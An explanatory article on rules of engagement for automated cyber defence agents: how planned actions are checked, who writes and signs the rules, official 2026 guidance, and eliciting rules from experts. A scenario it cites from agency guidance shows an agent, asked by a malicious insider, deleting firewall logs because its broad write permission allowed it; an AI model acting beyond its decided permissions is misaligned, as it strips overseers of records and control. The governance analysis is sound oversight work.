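# Experts' rules of engagement for automated cyber defence: who writes them and how they become machine-checkable

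## What automated cyber defence does and why it needs rules

Automated cyber defence is software that responds to attacks on computers and networks without waiting for a person to carry out each step. Such a program, called a *defence agent*, can cut an infected laptop off from the network or delete a malicious file within moments of detecting the problem. It can also act on the wrong laptop or file. The people who run it therefore specify what it may do alone, what needs a person's confirmation, and what it must never do. These limits are its *rules of engagement*, a military term for directives on when forces may enter and continue combat. A *domain expert*, someone who knows the protected system and its purpose, usually states the rules in ordinary language. A person or program then has to turn them into something a computer can check.

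### Detection and response

An intrusion detection system watches traffic, logs and files for signs of an attack and raises an alert. An intrusion response system chooses a countermeasure and carries it out. Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *REGARD*, describe detection as a mature field with decades of research behind it, and response as one where researchers are still working out the basics. The two overlap somewhat, since many detection products also drop suspicious connections or quarantine files. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, acknowledges this but still classes most existing tools as monitoring tools that do little to plan a response of several steps or repair the damage afterwards, and leave both to human analysts and administrators.

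A false alarm from a detector takes up some of an analyst's time, but if the alarm triggers an automated response, the mistake changes a working system.

| Response | Intended effect | Harm when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Keeps an intruder from moving on to other machines | Staff and other systems lose whatever the machine provided |
| Block a network address | Cuts off the attacker's traffic | Shuts out customers, suppliers or another operator using that address |
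| Delete a file | Removes a malicious program | Destroys data, or disables software that needed the file |
| Restore from backup | Returns the machine to its state before the attack | Erases legitimate work done since the backup, and may bring back the weakness the attacker used |

How much harm an automated response can do depends on the *managed system*, the computer, network or plant that the agent protects. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) points out that in a power grid, even seconds of disruption can cause outages and safety hazards, and an automatic block on traffic may affect a neighbouring operator before anyone has had time to warn it. Attackers can also exploit the response itself. Panigrahi and colleagues note that an attacker may want a particular reaction and probe for it. If an agent isolates every machine with a certain symptom,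 anyone who can fake the symptom can take machines offline.

The case for letting software act anyway is mostly about time and staff. Kott argues that there are too few human experts, and that capable malware may begin by jamming or spoofing the link to a remote monitoring centre. Some attacks, such as the takeover of a car at speed, leave seconds or less to respond. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of a compromised substation that the grid may have to isolate within milliseconds to stop failures from cascading, while approval for such a step takes minutes or longer. Their scenario is stylised, but the time pressure is real. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has warned that AI lets attackers do in minutes what once took weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber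 Shield” for Defense*. In November 2026 the centre's chief technology officer, Whitehouse (2026), described in *CTO at NCSC Summary* how various attackers were using AI agents to break into systems. The attacks were fast and numerous, but the weaknesses they found were unsophisticated and well understood. Automation ought to help most with a problem of volume like this.

### The response loop

Engineers commonly describe a defence agent as a loop of four steps around a shared store of knowledge. The scheme comes from autonomic computing, the study of computer systems that manage themselves, and its usual name is MAPE-K, after the initials of its parts. Take a small online shop:

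1. *Monitor.* The agent collects logs and measurements from the managed system. At three in the morning, one staff account starts downloading thousands of customer records.
2. *Analyse.* It compares this with normal behaviour and concludes that somebody has probably stolen the account.
3. *Plan.* It works out a way back to a safe state: disable the account, block the address that the downloads go to, and take the web server offline while it looks for further damage.
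4. *Execute.* It carries out those steps on the managed system, often through the same tools that administrators use to change settings on many machines at once.

The K is the knowledge store that all four steps use. It may hold a list of the machines, a description of normal traffic and a record of what the agent has already done. Monitoring and analysis make up the detection system, while planning and execution make up the response system.

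A *rule checker* fits naturally between plan and execute, when the agent has chosen a concrete *planned action* but has not yet carried it out. The checker compares the action with the rules and allows, changes or blocks it. In the shop, it might allow the first two steps and block the third, because the owner has ruled out taking the web server offline without a call to the duty manager. Panigrahi and colleagues, whose REGARD system puts a checker at this point, reported that they found no earlier response system that could validate and constrain planned actions.

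A checker in this position does not depend on how the planner chose the action, so the same rules can govern a fixed script, a trained neural network or a language model. But it can use only the information in the planned action and the knowledge store. If the action is "isolate 10.0.4.17" and no record shows that this address belongs to a machine that runs hospital ventilators, a rule that protects ventilators will not apply, however well it is written.

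### The AICA design

REGARD builds on a design called the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA). A NATO research group that started work in 2016 published the design in 2018 and revised it heavily in 2019. The revised version, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), describes a scenario involving a single military vehicle, vessel or drone with one or more computers on board, at least one of which is already infected with malware. The enemy is jamming the radio, or the crew is keeping silent to avoid detection. Nobody on board has the skill or time to fight an intrusion, so software on the vehicle has to do it, mostly alone. The design was a blueprint, and the group knew of no available agent with such abilities when it wrote.

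The design has five functions. Sensing and world state identification corresponds to the monitor and analyse steps of the loop. Planning and action selection proposes several responses, chooses among them, removes whatever does not fit the situation and adds precautions. Action execution carries out the plan and monitors its effects. Learning and knowledge improvement updates the knowledge store. Collaboration and negotiation, which the basic loop lacks, lets an agent consult other agents or a central command when it can reach them.

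The agent needs rules of engagement because some of its actions are destructive. Kott and colleagues allow it to delete or quarantine software only under such rules, and only on the computer where it resides. They acknowledge that an action may still "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data, and they want commanders to weigh that risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

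Two features of the design make checking harder than the simple loop suggests. First, the execution function can adjust a plan while it is running if a step fails or has unexpected effects, so the checker has to review the altered actions as well as the original plan. Second, when there is no time to deliberate, Kott expects the agent to fall back on "condition-action" rules, which tie a response directly to a symptom. These rules prescribe actions, whereas rules of engagement limit them, so the quick responses need checking as much as the considered ones.

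### Three classes of action

Panigrahi and colleagues sort a defence agent's possible actions into those it can take automatically, those a human operator must confirm, and those it must never take. A smart-grid scenario from Yazdinejad and colleagues shows how this might work. When the agent detects a threat with high confidence, it automatically isolates parts of the network, reroutes control traffic and blocks suspicious outside sources. It needs a person's authorisation to alter the logic of the protection relays, which disconnect equipment when something goes wrong, or to operate physical switches.

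Permission to act alone nearly always comes with conditions. The grid agent is allowed to isolate a network segment because its confidence in the detection has passed a threshold. Below that threshold, the same action might need an operator. The classes therefore apply to an action in its circumstances, so isolating a receptionist's laptop and isolating a substation may fall into different classes even though the command is the same.

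In the AICA scenario, a remote controller can observe, direct and modify the agent's actions, but the link is expected to be down often. Whoever writes a rule that requires confirmation therefore also has to decide what the agent does when nobody answers. If it goes ahead after a minute's silence, the action has in effect become automatic. If it waits indefinitely, the rule in effect bans the action for as long as the link stays down, which may be just when the attack is at its worst.

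Actions that reach beyond the defender's own network are the clearest candidates for an outright ban. An automated system can compute a counterattack as one of its responses, and Panigrahi and colleagues want administrators to specify which actions are forbidden so that the software does not provoke another party or break international law. They also concede that such decisions take judgement, so nobody can fully specify them, even for people. This is a problem for anyone hoping to write the rules for a machine.

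### From a sentence to a formal rule

"Don't take the payment server down during business hours" is a perfectly good rule for a colleague. A program can do nothing with it until somebody settles which machine is the payment server, which actions count as taking it down, and when business hours begin and end. A *formal rule* is one in a language with exact meaning, so that a program can decide whether a planned action complies. One formal version of the sentence, in a made-up notation, would be:

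```
block if  action is "isolate" or "shut down"
     and  target is "pay-01"
     and  day is Monday to Friday
     and  time is between 09:00 and 17:00
```

Suppose the shop also trades on Saturdays. The expert meant the rule to cover them, but the person who wrote the formal version overlooked them. This is a *translation error*, a difference in meaning between the rule the expert stated and the formal rule. The computer will apply the formal rule as written, so if the agent isolates the payment server at noon on a Saturday, the log will show no violation.

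A *coverage gap* is a situation for which no expert stated a rule, or whose rule was lost when it was translated into machine-checkable form. Suppose the firm moved its payment records to a new database server and nobody thought to write a rule for it. If the agent isolates that server, payments stop, just as they would if it had isolated the payment server.

The usual protection against gaps is *default deny*, which means the checker blocks any action that no rule matches. If the agent plans to isolate the new database and no rule covers that action, the database stays connected. Default deny would also have blocked the Saturday mistake, provided that no broader permission covered the payment server. But if an intruder really is in the database, the agent leaves it connected until a person steps in, and the NATO group's argument about the harm of doing nothing fully applies.

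Default deny also does not protect against a permission that is too broad. Suppose an expert says that the agent may isolate office laptops, but the formal rule allows it to isolate any machine on the office network, which includes the payment server. The agent could then isolate the payment server, because the default does not apply to an action that a rule permits. If the mistake were in a ban instead, the default might still block the action.

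### How things stand in late 2026

Most automated response still runs on fixed playbooks, which are scripts of the form "if this alert appears, take these steps". Companies often run them on security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms, which connect the alerts from one product to the controls of another. People have approved each step of a playbook in advance, so the script itself largely limits what the software can do. Separate rules matter more once software chooses among responses. In July 2026, Yazdinejad and colleagues wrote that adaptive systems with some freedom of choice were emerging in constrained settings, and judged fully independent ones "largely conceptual or early stage".

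Researchers have also trained defence agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. They do this mostly in simulated networks, where wrongly isolating a server does no real damage. Agents built on language models are instead arriving as general office and engineering tools. An NCSC blog post republished by New Business describes AI tools that plan and take actions as "starting to appear in real organisations", and lists cyber defence among their possible benefits. It passes on advice to start small and keep to low-risk tasks.

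The most ambitious public plan is Britain's Cyber Shield. Ministers previewed it in April 2026, and in May the director of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, presented a blueprint for a national capability to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The NCSC published more detail on 7 July but gave no timeline. "Red" agents would probe critical infrastructure for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend it in real time, all under the control of the organisations that own the infrastructure. The plan requires six functions. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of weaknesses does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Another function is automatic blocking of known malicious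 domains at national scale, where one wrong entry could cut a legitimate site off from a large part of the country.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that the agents are to work within parameters set by their owners, government bodies or regulators, who may well disagree about the rules. The practitioners quoted there mostly had more mundane worries. Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio warned that old equipment would keep defence from running at machine speed, and asked how the project would handle identity, data quality and governance. Data quality matters for the rules too, since a checker with an out-of-date inventory will protect the wrong machines.

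HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £60 million for Cyber Shield on 24 October, including a £25 million challenge fund for British companies. It also promised to scope a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new products, to support the use of defence agents in critical infrastructure, the public sector and industry. Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) observed that the announcement gave no deployment date and did not specify how far the tools would act without human oversight. A month before the announcement, Dave Chismon opened *One does not simply defend agentically*, a post on the NCSC's blog, with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical, while "all defensive problems are political problems".

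## Who writes and approves the rules

Suppose the online shop asks four of its staff what a defence agent may do when it finds an intruder on the payment server. The security analyst wants the server taken off the network at once, because the intruder gets more customer records every minute. The head of sales wants it to stay online until the shop closes. The system administrator mentions that the server also prints the warehouse's shipping labels, which neither the analyst nor the head of sales knew. The lawyer wants the disk copied before anyone changes anything on the server.

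Each of them is right about something, but the agent can follow only one rule, so somebody needs the authority to choose it. This is roughly what Flake's maxim about political problems means in practice. *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, advising defenders to stop mimicking attackers' use of AI and solve the problem by "explicitly considering the constraints". Most of those constraints are in the heads of people who don't work in security.

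### What each candidate knows and lacks

| Candidate | Knows | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | How attacks unfold and how often the detector is wrong | What an hour without a given machine costs |
| Owner of the business or plant process | What has to keep running, and when | Which computers the process depends on |
| System administrator | How machines depend on each other and how to undo a change | The authority to decide whose work may stop |
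| Lawyer | Duties to customers, neighbours and the state | Knowledge of the network and of what the agent can do |
| Commander or senior executive | How much risk the organisation will accept | Time and technical detail |
| Vendor | What the agent can do and how it has failed elsewhere | Knowledge of this particular site |
| Regulator | Effects on the public and on other operators | Day-to-day contact with the system |

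Security analysts are the obvious people to write the rules, since they often write playbooks already. But analysts and process owners will each tend to write rules that prevent the failure they get blamed for, which is an intruder getting away for analysts and an outage for process owners. On an industrial plant, a gap in knowledge can be dangerous as well as expensive. For example, the process engineer may be the only person who knows that a certain pump keeps running at its last speed when its controller loses its network connection.

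The first rules are usually the vendor's default settings, and a customer who accepts them has let the vendor write the rules. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), a joint report from research centres at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute, Lohn, Knack and colleagues observed that companies were deciding how much autonomy cyber defence systems had, without input from policymakers, and that trade secrecy hid the reasons. They cite a single interviewee, from the British government, for this, but the account fits the way organisations buy software.

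### One expert or two

REGARD, the rule checker from the previous section, has two human roles. The system administrator deploys the software, backs up the rule database and restricts the management screens to the internal network. Panigrahi and colleagues make the domain expert accountable for creating and validating the rules. This expert is supposed to know the business and the organisation's security as well as the managed system. A small firm may well employ such a person, but in a power company that knowledge is split among several people in different buildings.

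The paper is also inconsistent about who writes the rules. In other passages, "organizational administrators" configure them, or the "human operator" supplies the instructions. This may just be loose wording, but an organisation copying the design would have to choose one, because an administrator and a process owner would write different rules.

When an action needs a person's approval, REGARD's web interface can request it from an administrator. That administrator may have had no part in writing the rule and may not know why it exists. An expert who writes a rule that requires approval should therefore include what the administrator should check before giving it.

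Validating a rule involves two checks, and the expert who wrote it is well placed to do only one of them. Only the expert can check that the formal rule matches what they meant, and they are the person most likely to notice if it leaves out Saturdays, for example. It is harder for them to check that what they meant was sensible. A head of sales who has never heard of the shipping labels will not notice that they are missing from the rule, however carefully she rereads it, while the administrator might notice in seconds.

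Requiring a second person also helps protect against stolen logins. If one login can both create and activate a rule, an intruder who steals it can give the agent permission to delete the backups. The checker would then allow the deletion, and the log would record it as compliant. In guidance from May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies recommend a similar precaution inside agent systems. They want developers to separate the agents that coordinate, read and act, and to stop any agent from changing its own privileges. Their advice is about software, but the concern about one party widening its own powers applies to people too.

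Requiring a second person to approve each rule has drawbacks. An approver who doesn't understand the rule may sign it anyway, and each signatory then relies on the other to have checked it. Some firms have nobody else to ask. During an attack, default deny may also block a sensible action that nobody foresaw, and searching for an approver wastes time. Letting a duty manager authorise that one action without changing the rule partly avoids this problem. This assessment rests on reasoning, without measured error rates with or without a second approver. On balance, a second signature seems worth having for any rule that gives the agent more freedom. It matters less for a rule that restricts the agent, though a hasty ban can also do harm by stopping the agent from disconnecting an intruder.

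### What carries over from the military

Armed forces have dealt with the question of who writes and approves such rules for much longer. Panigrahi and colleagues point to two established sets of rules of engagement, one from the United Nations and one from the US Department of Defense. The Department of Defense has separate rules for peacetime and wartime. In conventional doctrine, a commander has the authority to engage an enemy but should exhaust other options first.

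The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues the American standing rules of engagement with the Secretary of Defense's approval, and commanders lower down can request additions for a particular mission. Operations staff draft these requests with military lawyers, who check them against the law of armed conflict and national policy. The commander decides after hearing the lawyers' advice. A subordinate commander can generally tighten the rules for their own troops but needs permission from above to loosen them.

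A company could adopt much of this. Head office might issue a short list of bans and permissions for all its sites, and a plant manager could then add bans but not remove any. Lawyers would read the rules before the agent goes live, while there is still time to debate them, and one identifiable person would sign them.

The right of self-defence carries over less well to companies. American commanders keep the right and the duty to defend their units, whatever else the rules restrict, but a company under cyber attack has no comparable right to go after the attacker's machines. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorisation. It exempts authorised law enforcement and intelligence work, but not businesses that hit back. Most companies' lawyers will therefore refuse to approve an automated counterattack.

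Although it was writing for armed forces, the NATO group behind the AICA design banned the agent from destructive actions beyond its own computer, including deleting malware from a neighbouring machine. The ban is part of the design, so a commander receives the agent with that rule already written. Leaving rules to the designers is reasonable for a few absolute limits, but it would be a poor way to decide when a payment server may go offline, because the designers don't know the business that uses it.

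Military rules also rely on trained soldiers to interpret phrases like "hostile intent" in light of what is happening in front of them. For a defence agent, somebody has to replace the phrase with a test that software can run, and whoever chooses the test largely decides what counts as hostile intent.

### What the official bodies ask for

Lohn and colleagues made the oldest and most specific proposal for deciding how much freedom an agent should have. They interviewed 23 experts from government, industry, academia, defence research and international law. They started from the conflict between speed and risk, and noted that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval. They recommended that policymakers set targets for capability and trustworthiness, matched to the risk of the decisions an agent may make. This might produce levels of autonomy like those for self-driving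 vehicles, with more freedom for simple actions whose errors do little harm, and each level could have its own testing requirements. The thresholds might also shift with the threat, as the American military's DEFCON alert levels do.

The official guidance of 2026 follows the same principle but has no such scale. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners (two American agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and Britain) wrote it mainly about agents built on language models. They ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person must approve high-impact actions beforehand, and a request to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed it. System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary.

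The phrase "designers or operators" leaves a sizeable gap, since a vendor and its customer can each assume that the other has done the job. One of the agencies' scenarios shows what can follow. An organisation gives an agent broad permission to write to the file system so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider then asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its write permission also lets it delete logs, although nobody had decided that it should be able to.

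Chismon's September post has its own criteria. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, defenders should judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating a receptionist's laptop affects one person, and an administrator can undo it in a minute, whereas isolating the payment server affects every customer and may make orders fail in ways that take days to sort out. The criteria easily separate these two cases but help less with the machines in between, where someone still has to decide how much disruption is too much. A national body probably can't decide that for everyone. As Lohn and colleagues acknowledge, the right level depends on the deployment and on the organisation's tolerance for risk.

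Official advice is firmer on accountability. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want written policies to define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August calls for named responsibility for an agent's operations, real-time monitoring and the means to halt the agent immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. An organisation also needs someone responsible for what the agent is allowed to do, because the person who monitors it and can stop it may have had no say in those permissions.

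Chismon goes further and argues that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it, because a wrong move can do so much harm and success is so hard to measure. To the board, a patch that takes down remote access can look much like an attack. The difference, Martin quotes him as saying, is that "the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

Under this advice, organisations would rarely use an agent that needs elaborate rules of engagement. The six agencies tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Chismon suggests having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts as a good starting point, and he concedes that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem. An agent built on a language model that can cut off servers by itself is well outside those limits. A company might still have good reasons to use one,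 but an executive should make that choice knowingly, so that the agent isn't enabled unnoticed through a product setting.

### Authority at the moment of design

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires a response faster than people can judge it, authorise it or account for it. Existing regulation rests on the assumption that somebody was present to decide, but nobody is when software isolates a substation within milliseconds. People can still exercise authority by approving the system's design and constraints in advance. Accountability should therefore attach to the design as well. Otherwise, a regulator who asks who cut off the substation may find responsibility spread thinly across designers, vendors, operators and owners.

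Their remedy has two parts. An *autonomy envelope* is a document that lists what the system may do alone, what it must never touch, how long it may act before a person renews its permission, and what it falls back to if something fails. An *escalation threshold* determines when the system has to involve a person. In their notation, with words for the symbols:

```
escalate if  time > limit
         or  confidence < minimum
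         or  risk > maximum
         or  effect on outsiders > maximum
```

When the system crosses a threshold, it must either request authorisation or switch to a mode with less authority. Operators and regulators set the risk levels in advance.

These numbers look like technical settings, but they are business decisions, and a little arithmetic shows whose. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is genuine. Let *D* be the extra damage an attacker does while the agent waits for a person, and *W* the cost of isolating a healthy machine. If the person would make the right call, acting at once is better on average when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. This rearranges to:

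*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the delay costs the shop £5,000. If wrongly isolating the payment server on a Saturday afternoon costs £20,000 in lost sales, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 80% sure. At three in the morning, when the same mistake costs £500, the threshold falls to about 9%. For a receptionist's laptop, where the mistake costs £50, it is about 1%. No one can set the threshold alone, because the head of sales knows *W*, the analyst has the best idea of *D*, and the vendor ought to know whether the detector is right 80% of the time when it reports 80%.

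Approving responses at design time is older than agentic AI. Engineers choose the settings of protection relays long before a fault occurs, and companies approve playbooks before an alert. Yazdinejad and colleagues accept this for playbooks, and reserve the word "agentic" for systems that choose among several permitted responses. People who approve an envelope of permitted actions for such a system are less well informed than those who have read a playbook's steps. They are approving every combination of actions inside the envelope, including many that nobody has thought about.

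Not every attack is over in milliseconds. Lohn and colleagues note that large uploads and downloads take time, and that even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. Defenders can sometimes slow their own network or switch to manual operation so that people can keep up. Several of their interviewees warned that the pace of operations could exceed human capacity, and AI has made attackers faster since 2023. Still, the latency argument applies to particular actions on particular systems. It is a good reason to let an agent isolate a substation's network segment before a human decides, but not to let the same agent reset every password in the company, which can usually wait for a phone call.

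The claim about scattered responsibility seems weaker. Automated defences act too fast for anyone to decide at the moment of action, but an organisation can still record who decided beforehand. Yazdinejad and colleagues themselves want every action to be traceable to an authorised policy, and if someone has signed that policy, the company can answer the regulator's question. Legal liability is harder to settle. Lohn and colleagues expected disputes over who was at fault when an agent failed to stop an attack, overreacted to an imaginary one or was tricked. They also noted that similar disputes already arise over security vendors and penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, and saw no need for immediate regulation.

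Chismon's criteria for judging automation would have little purpose if a person had to approve every action as it happened, so his position is closer to the latency argument than it first appears. He can sensibly be read as requiring that a person weigh each kind of action, in its circumstances, before the agent may take it alone, and still be able to stop the agent afterwards. The disagreement is over how many kinds of action are predictable enough for the agent to take alone.

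### A workable allocation

No official body has published a standard division of these jobs. The division below follows from the arguments above and assumes an organisation large enough to give the main roles to different people.

| Kind of rule | Who proposes it | Who can veto it | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may act alone | Security analyst, using the process owner's estimate of what a mistake would cost | Process owner, system administrator | Process owner, or a senior executive if other departments depend on the machine |
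| The agent must ask first | Security analyst or process owner | System administrator, if nobody will be there to answer | Process owner, who also names the person to ask and decides what happens if they don't reply |
| The agent must never do this | Anyone | Nobody, but the analyst can appeal to a senior executive | Process owner |
| The action affects another organisation | Security analyst | Lawyer, the other organisation | Senior executive, with the regulator's approval where the law requires it |

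The vendor is missing from the table on purpose. The vendor should supply a list of everything the agent can do, including the defaults, and the analyst should treat each default like any other proposal. Regulators can also impose bans, which nobody inside the company may remove.

A veto should send the rule to the senior executive, who can overrule it in writing unless a lawyer has found the action illegal. The administrator's veto is important because the administrator is often the one who knows whether anybody can watch the agent or switch it off. Greenberg reports in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* that the British agency considers an agent unready for deployment if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. An administrator who can't do those things should be able to stop the deployment.

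Whoever signs a rule answers for what it permits, but not for everything that can go wrong with it. Suppose the agent isolates the payment server at noon on a Saturday. If the signed rule allowed that, the process owner answers for it. If the process owner signed a ban that covered Saturdays but the formal version left them out, whoever translated the rule and whoever reviewed the translation are at fault. If the rule was right but the inventory listed the payment server as an office laptop, the administrator has to account for the error. If the rule and the inventory were both right but the checker still allowed the action, the company should take the failure up with the vendor. If the agent asked first and the duty manager approved, the duty manager answers for the decision, provided the request clearly identified the machine.

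This determines who in the company has to explain the mistake and who has to fix it. Customers whose orders failed will still hold the company responsible, and whether it can recover anything from the vendor depends on the contract. In a ten-person company, the owner will probably propose, sign and answer for nearly every rule. The most useful second reader is then whoever looks after the computers, even if that is a contractor who comes in once a week.

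## Getting usable rules from experts

Imagine a water utility with 400 office workstations, a few dozen servers and a treatment plant. It has bought a defence agent and decided who signs the rules. The project manager asks those people what the agent may do. The security analyst wants infected machines taken off the network, and the plant engineer wants the agent kept away from the plant. The IT manager wants it to be careful with servers, the head of customer service doesn't want it to shut down the office, and the lawyer wants to keep the evidence. These requests are all reasonable, but a program couldn't check any of them.

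Getting usable rules from experts takes five steps, roughly in this order: list what the agent can do, list the machines and who depends on them, ask the experts about concrete incidents, record the exceptions that come up, and agree on what the words mean. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence in cyber defence. Its parts come from robotics, medicine and software engineering.

### Listing actions and machines

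The vendor can supply a list of actions, but the names in a product menu may not show everything an action does. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an update permission also let an agent delete logs. A useful list therefore describes effects, such as cutting a machine off the network, erasing a disk or deleting any file.

The list also shows which rules are possible. Before writing rules for a robot that helps people dress, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, asked roboticists what the robot could do, since a rule about facial recognition is useless for a robot that can't recognise faces. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, make identifying the agent's abilities the first step of their process.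 They point out that a new ability can create a problem, as a camera does for privacy, and that some rules require abilities nobody had planned. At the utility, a rule that requires the duty manager's confirmation can't be followed if the agent has no way to contact them. If nobody can find compatible abilities and rules, Calinescu and colleagues consider abandoning the project a valid outcome.

For each machine, the project manager should ask what it does, who would phone first if it went down, and what else would stop working. The utility doesn't need 400 separate rules for its workstations, so the next step is to sort the machines into groups that can share a rule. It is easy to put a machine in the wrong group. A server that looks like ordinary office equipment belongs with the plant if it supplies the plant's daily pumping schedule. The plant engineer and the system administrator should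 both read the list.

### What experts leave out

The plant engineer may never mention that the control servers must stay connected, because colleagues already know it. *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), a report on software for maritime surveyors, calls such facts "unknown knowns", meaning that users know them, sometimes without realising it, but developers don't. A developer who lacks the background can't easily ask about them.

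The best numbers on what experts leave out come from surgery. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a study in which researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared what the experts said with a list of 46 steps they had drawn up with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the experts left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions.

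The missing decisions should most worry anyone collecting rules, since a rule of engagement is a decision made in advance. In interviews afterwards, the same experts described 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 with prompting, so about a third were still missing. These percentages won't carry over to a water utility, because only three experts took part and teaching an operation is a different task from stating limits for software. The researchers attribute the omissions to practice, which makes knowledge automatic, so that experts leave it out without meaning to. That explanation probably does carry over.

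Studies of security analysts suggest the same but don't count omissions. *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) cites earlier interview studies that found unspoken knowledge of the local network to be key to the work. It also notes that security teams are busy and by default don't discuss details with outsiders, which is a reason to have an employee run the interviews instead of the vendor. Cho interviewed ten analysts about how they handle threats and noted that unspoken knowledge was known to speed up medical emergency responses but was poorly understood in IT.

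### Putting incidents to the experts

Experts can more easily say what an agent should do in a specific situation than recall what it should never do. An interviewer might ask what should happen if the detector reports ransomware on the billing server at two on a Sunday morning and the duty manager isn't answering the phone. The interviewer can then change one fact at a time, asking whether the answer would be different at noon on a Tuesday, for a workstation, or if the alarm turned out to be false. Whenever the answer changes, the fact that changed it probably belongs in a rule.

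*A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several ways of collecting this kind of knowledge: watching people work, asking them to think aloud, interviewing them with probing questions, and going back over critical incidents. All of these would work at the utility. The analyst could talk through a real alert while handling it, and the plant engineer could go through the last outage minute by minute. Past incidents have the advantage of being real, but they don't cover attacks or mistakes the utility hasn't yet experienced, so it needs invented incidents too.

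One invented incident should involve a failure of the defence itself. For example, a faulty update might make the detector report a standard office program as malware on all 400 workstations. An agent with permission to isolate any workstation reported as infected would then disconnect the entire office. The analyst may not think of this, because analysts spend their time on attackers, but the head of customer service will immediately object to such a shutdown.

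It also helps to interview people separately before bringing them together. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 analysts and managers from security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks, and found inherent disagreements between the two groups. Separate interviews reveal where an analyst and an IT manager would give different answers about the same incident, whereas in a joint meeting the more junior of the two might never speak up.

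### The SLEEC method

The incidents soon produce exceptions. One way to record them is SLEEC, a method from robotics named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. Townsend and colleagues designed it so that carers, lawyers, ethicists and other non-programmers could help write a robot's rules. Later researchers have applied it to health monitors, forest-protection drones and driver-monitoring systems. Using it for a defence agent is an extrapolation, but the problem of getting exceptions from non-programmers is much the same.

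The method has five stages, which Townsend and colleagues illustrate with a rule about curtains:

1. *Identify the principles at stake.* For the dressing robot, they include the user's autonomy, privacy and protection from harm.
2. *Connect the principles to the robot's abilities and write a first rule.* Following instructions is a practical stand-in for respecting autonomy, and the robot can hear instructions and move the curtains. The first rule is that when the user tells it to open the curtains, it opens them.
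3. *Look for concerns.* The user might be undressed.
4. *Resolve conflicts.* Autonomy favours opening the curtains and privacy favours leaving them closed. The people consulted decide that privacy matters more here, so they add an exception: if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.
5. *Record the rule's effects on each principle and check it again.* A refusal might distress the user badly. That is a new concern, so the rule goes back to the third stage and comes out with a second exception, under which the robot opens the curtains for a highly distressed user.

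The work ends when another round no longer makes anyone more confident in the rule. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure of having found every exception. For the utility, the principles might be keeping the water supply safe, stopping the intruder and preserving evidence. The later stages would work in the same way.

A finished rule has the form "when *trigger* then *response* unless *condition* in which case *other response*". Researchers have since turned this into a small formal language. One care-robot rule from Calinescu and colleagues is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". Names that start with a capital letter are events, which happen at a moment, and names that start with a small letter are measures, which the robot can look up at any time.

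Writing rules in this language is still a kind of programming, even though it resembles English. For *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a doctor and two engineers, to write rules in it. The group wrote 233 rules, and automatic checks found 40 problems in them, such as conflicts. The participants found the work difficult and slow because the software didn't flag typos, wrong data types or events they had forgotten to define, so they often had to guess what was wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues have since added error messages and automatic completion.

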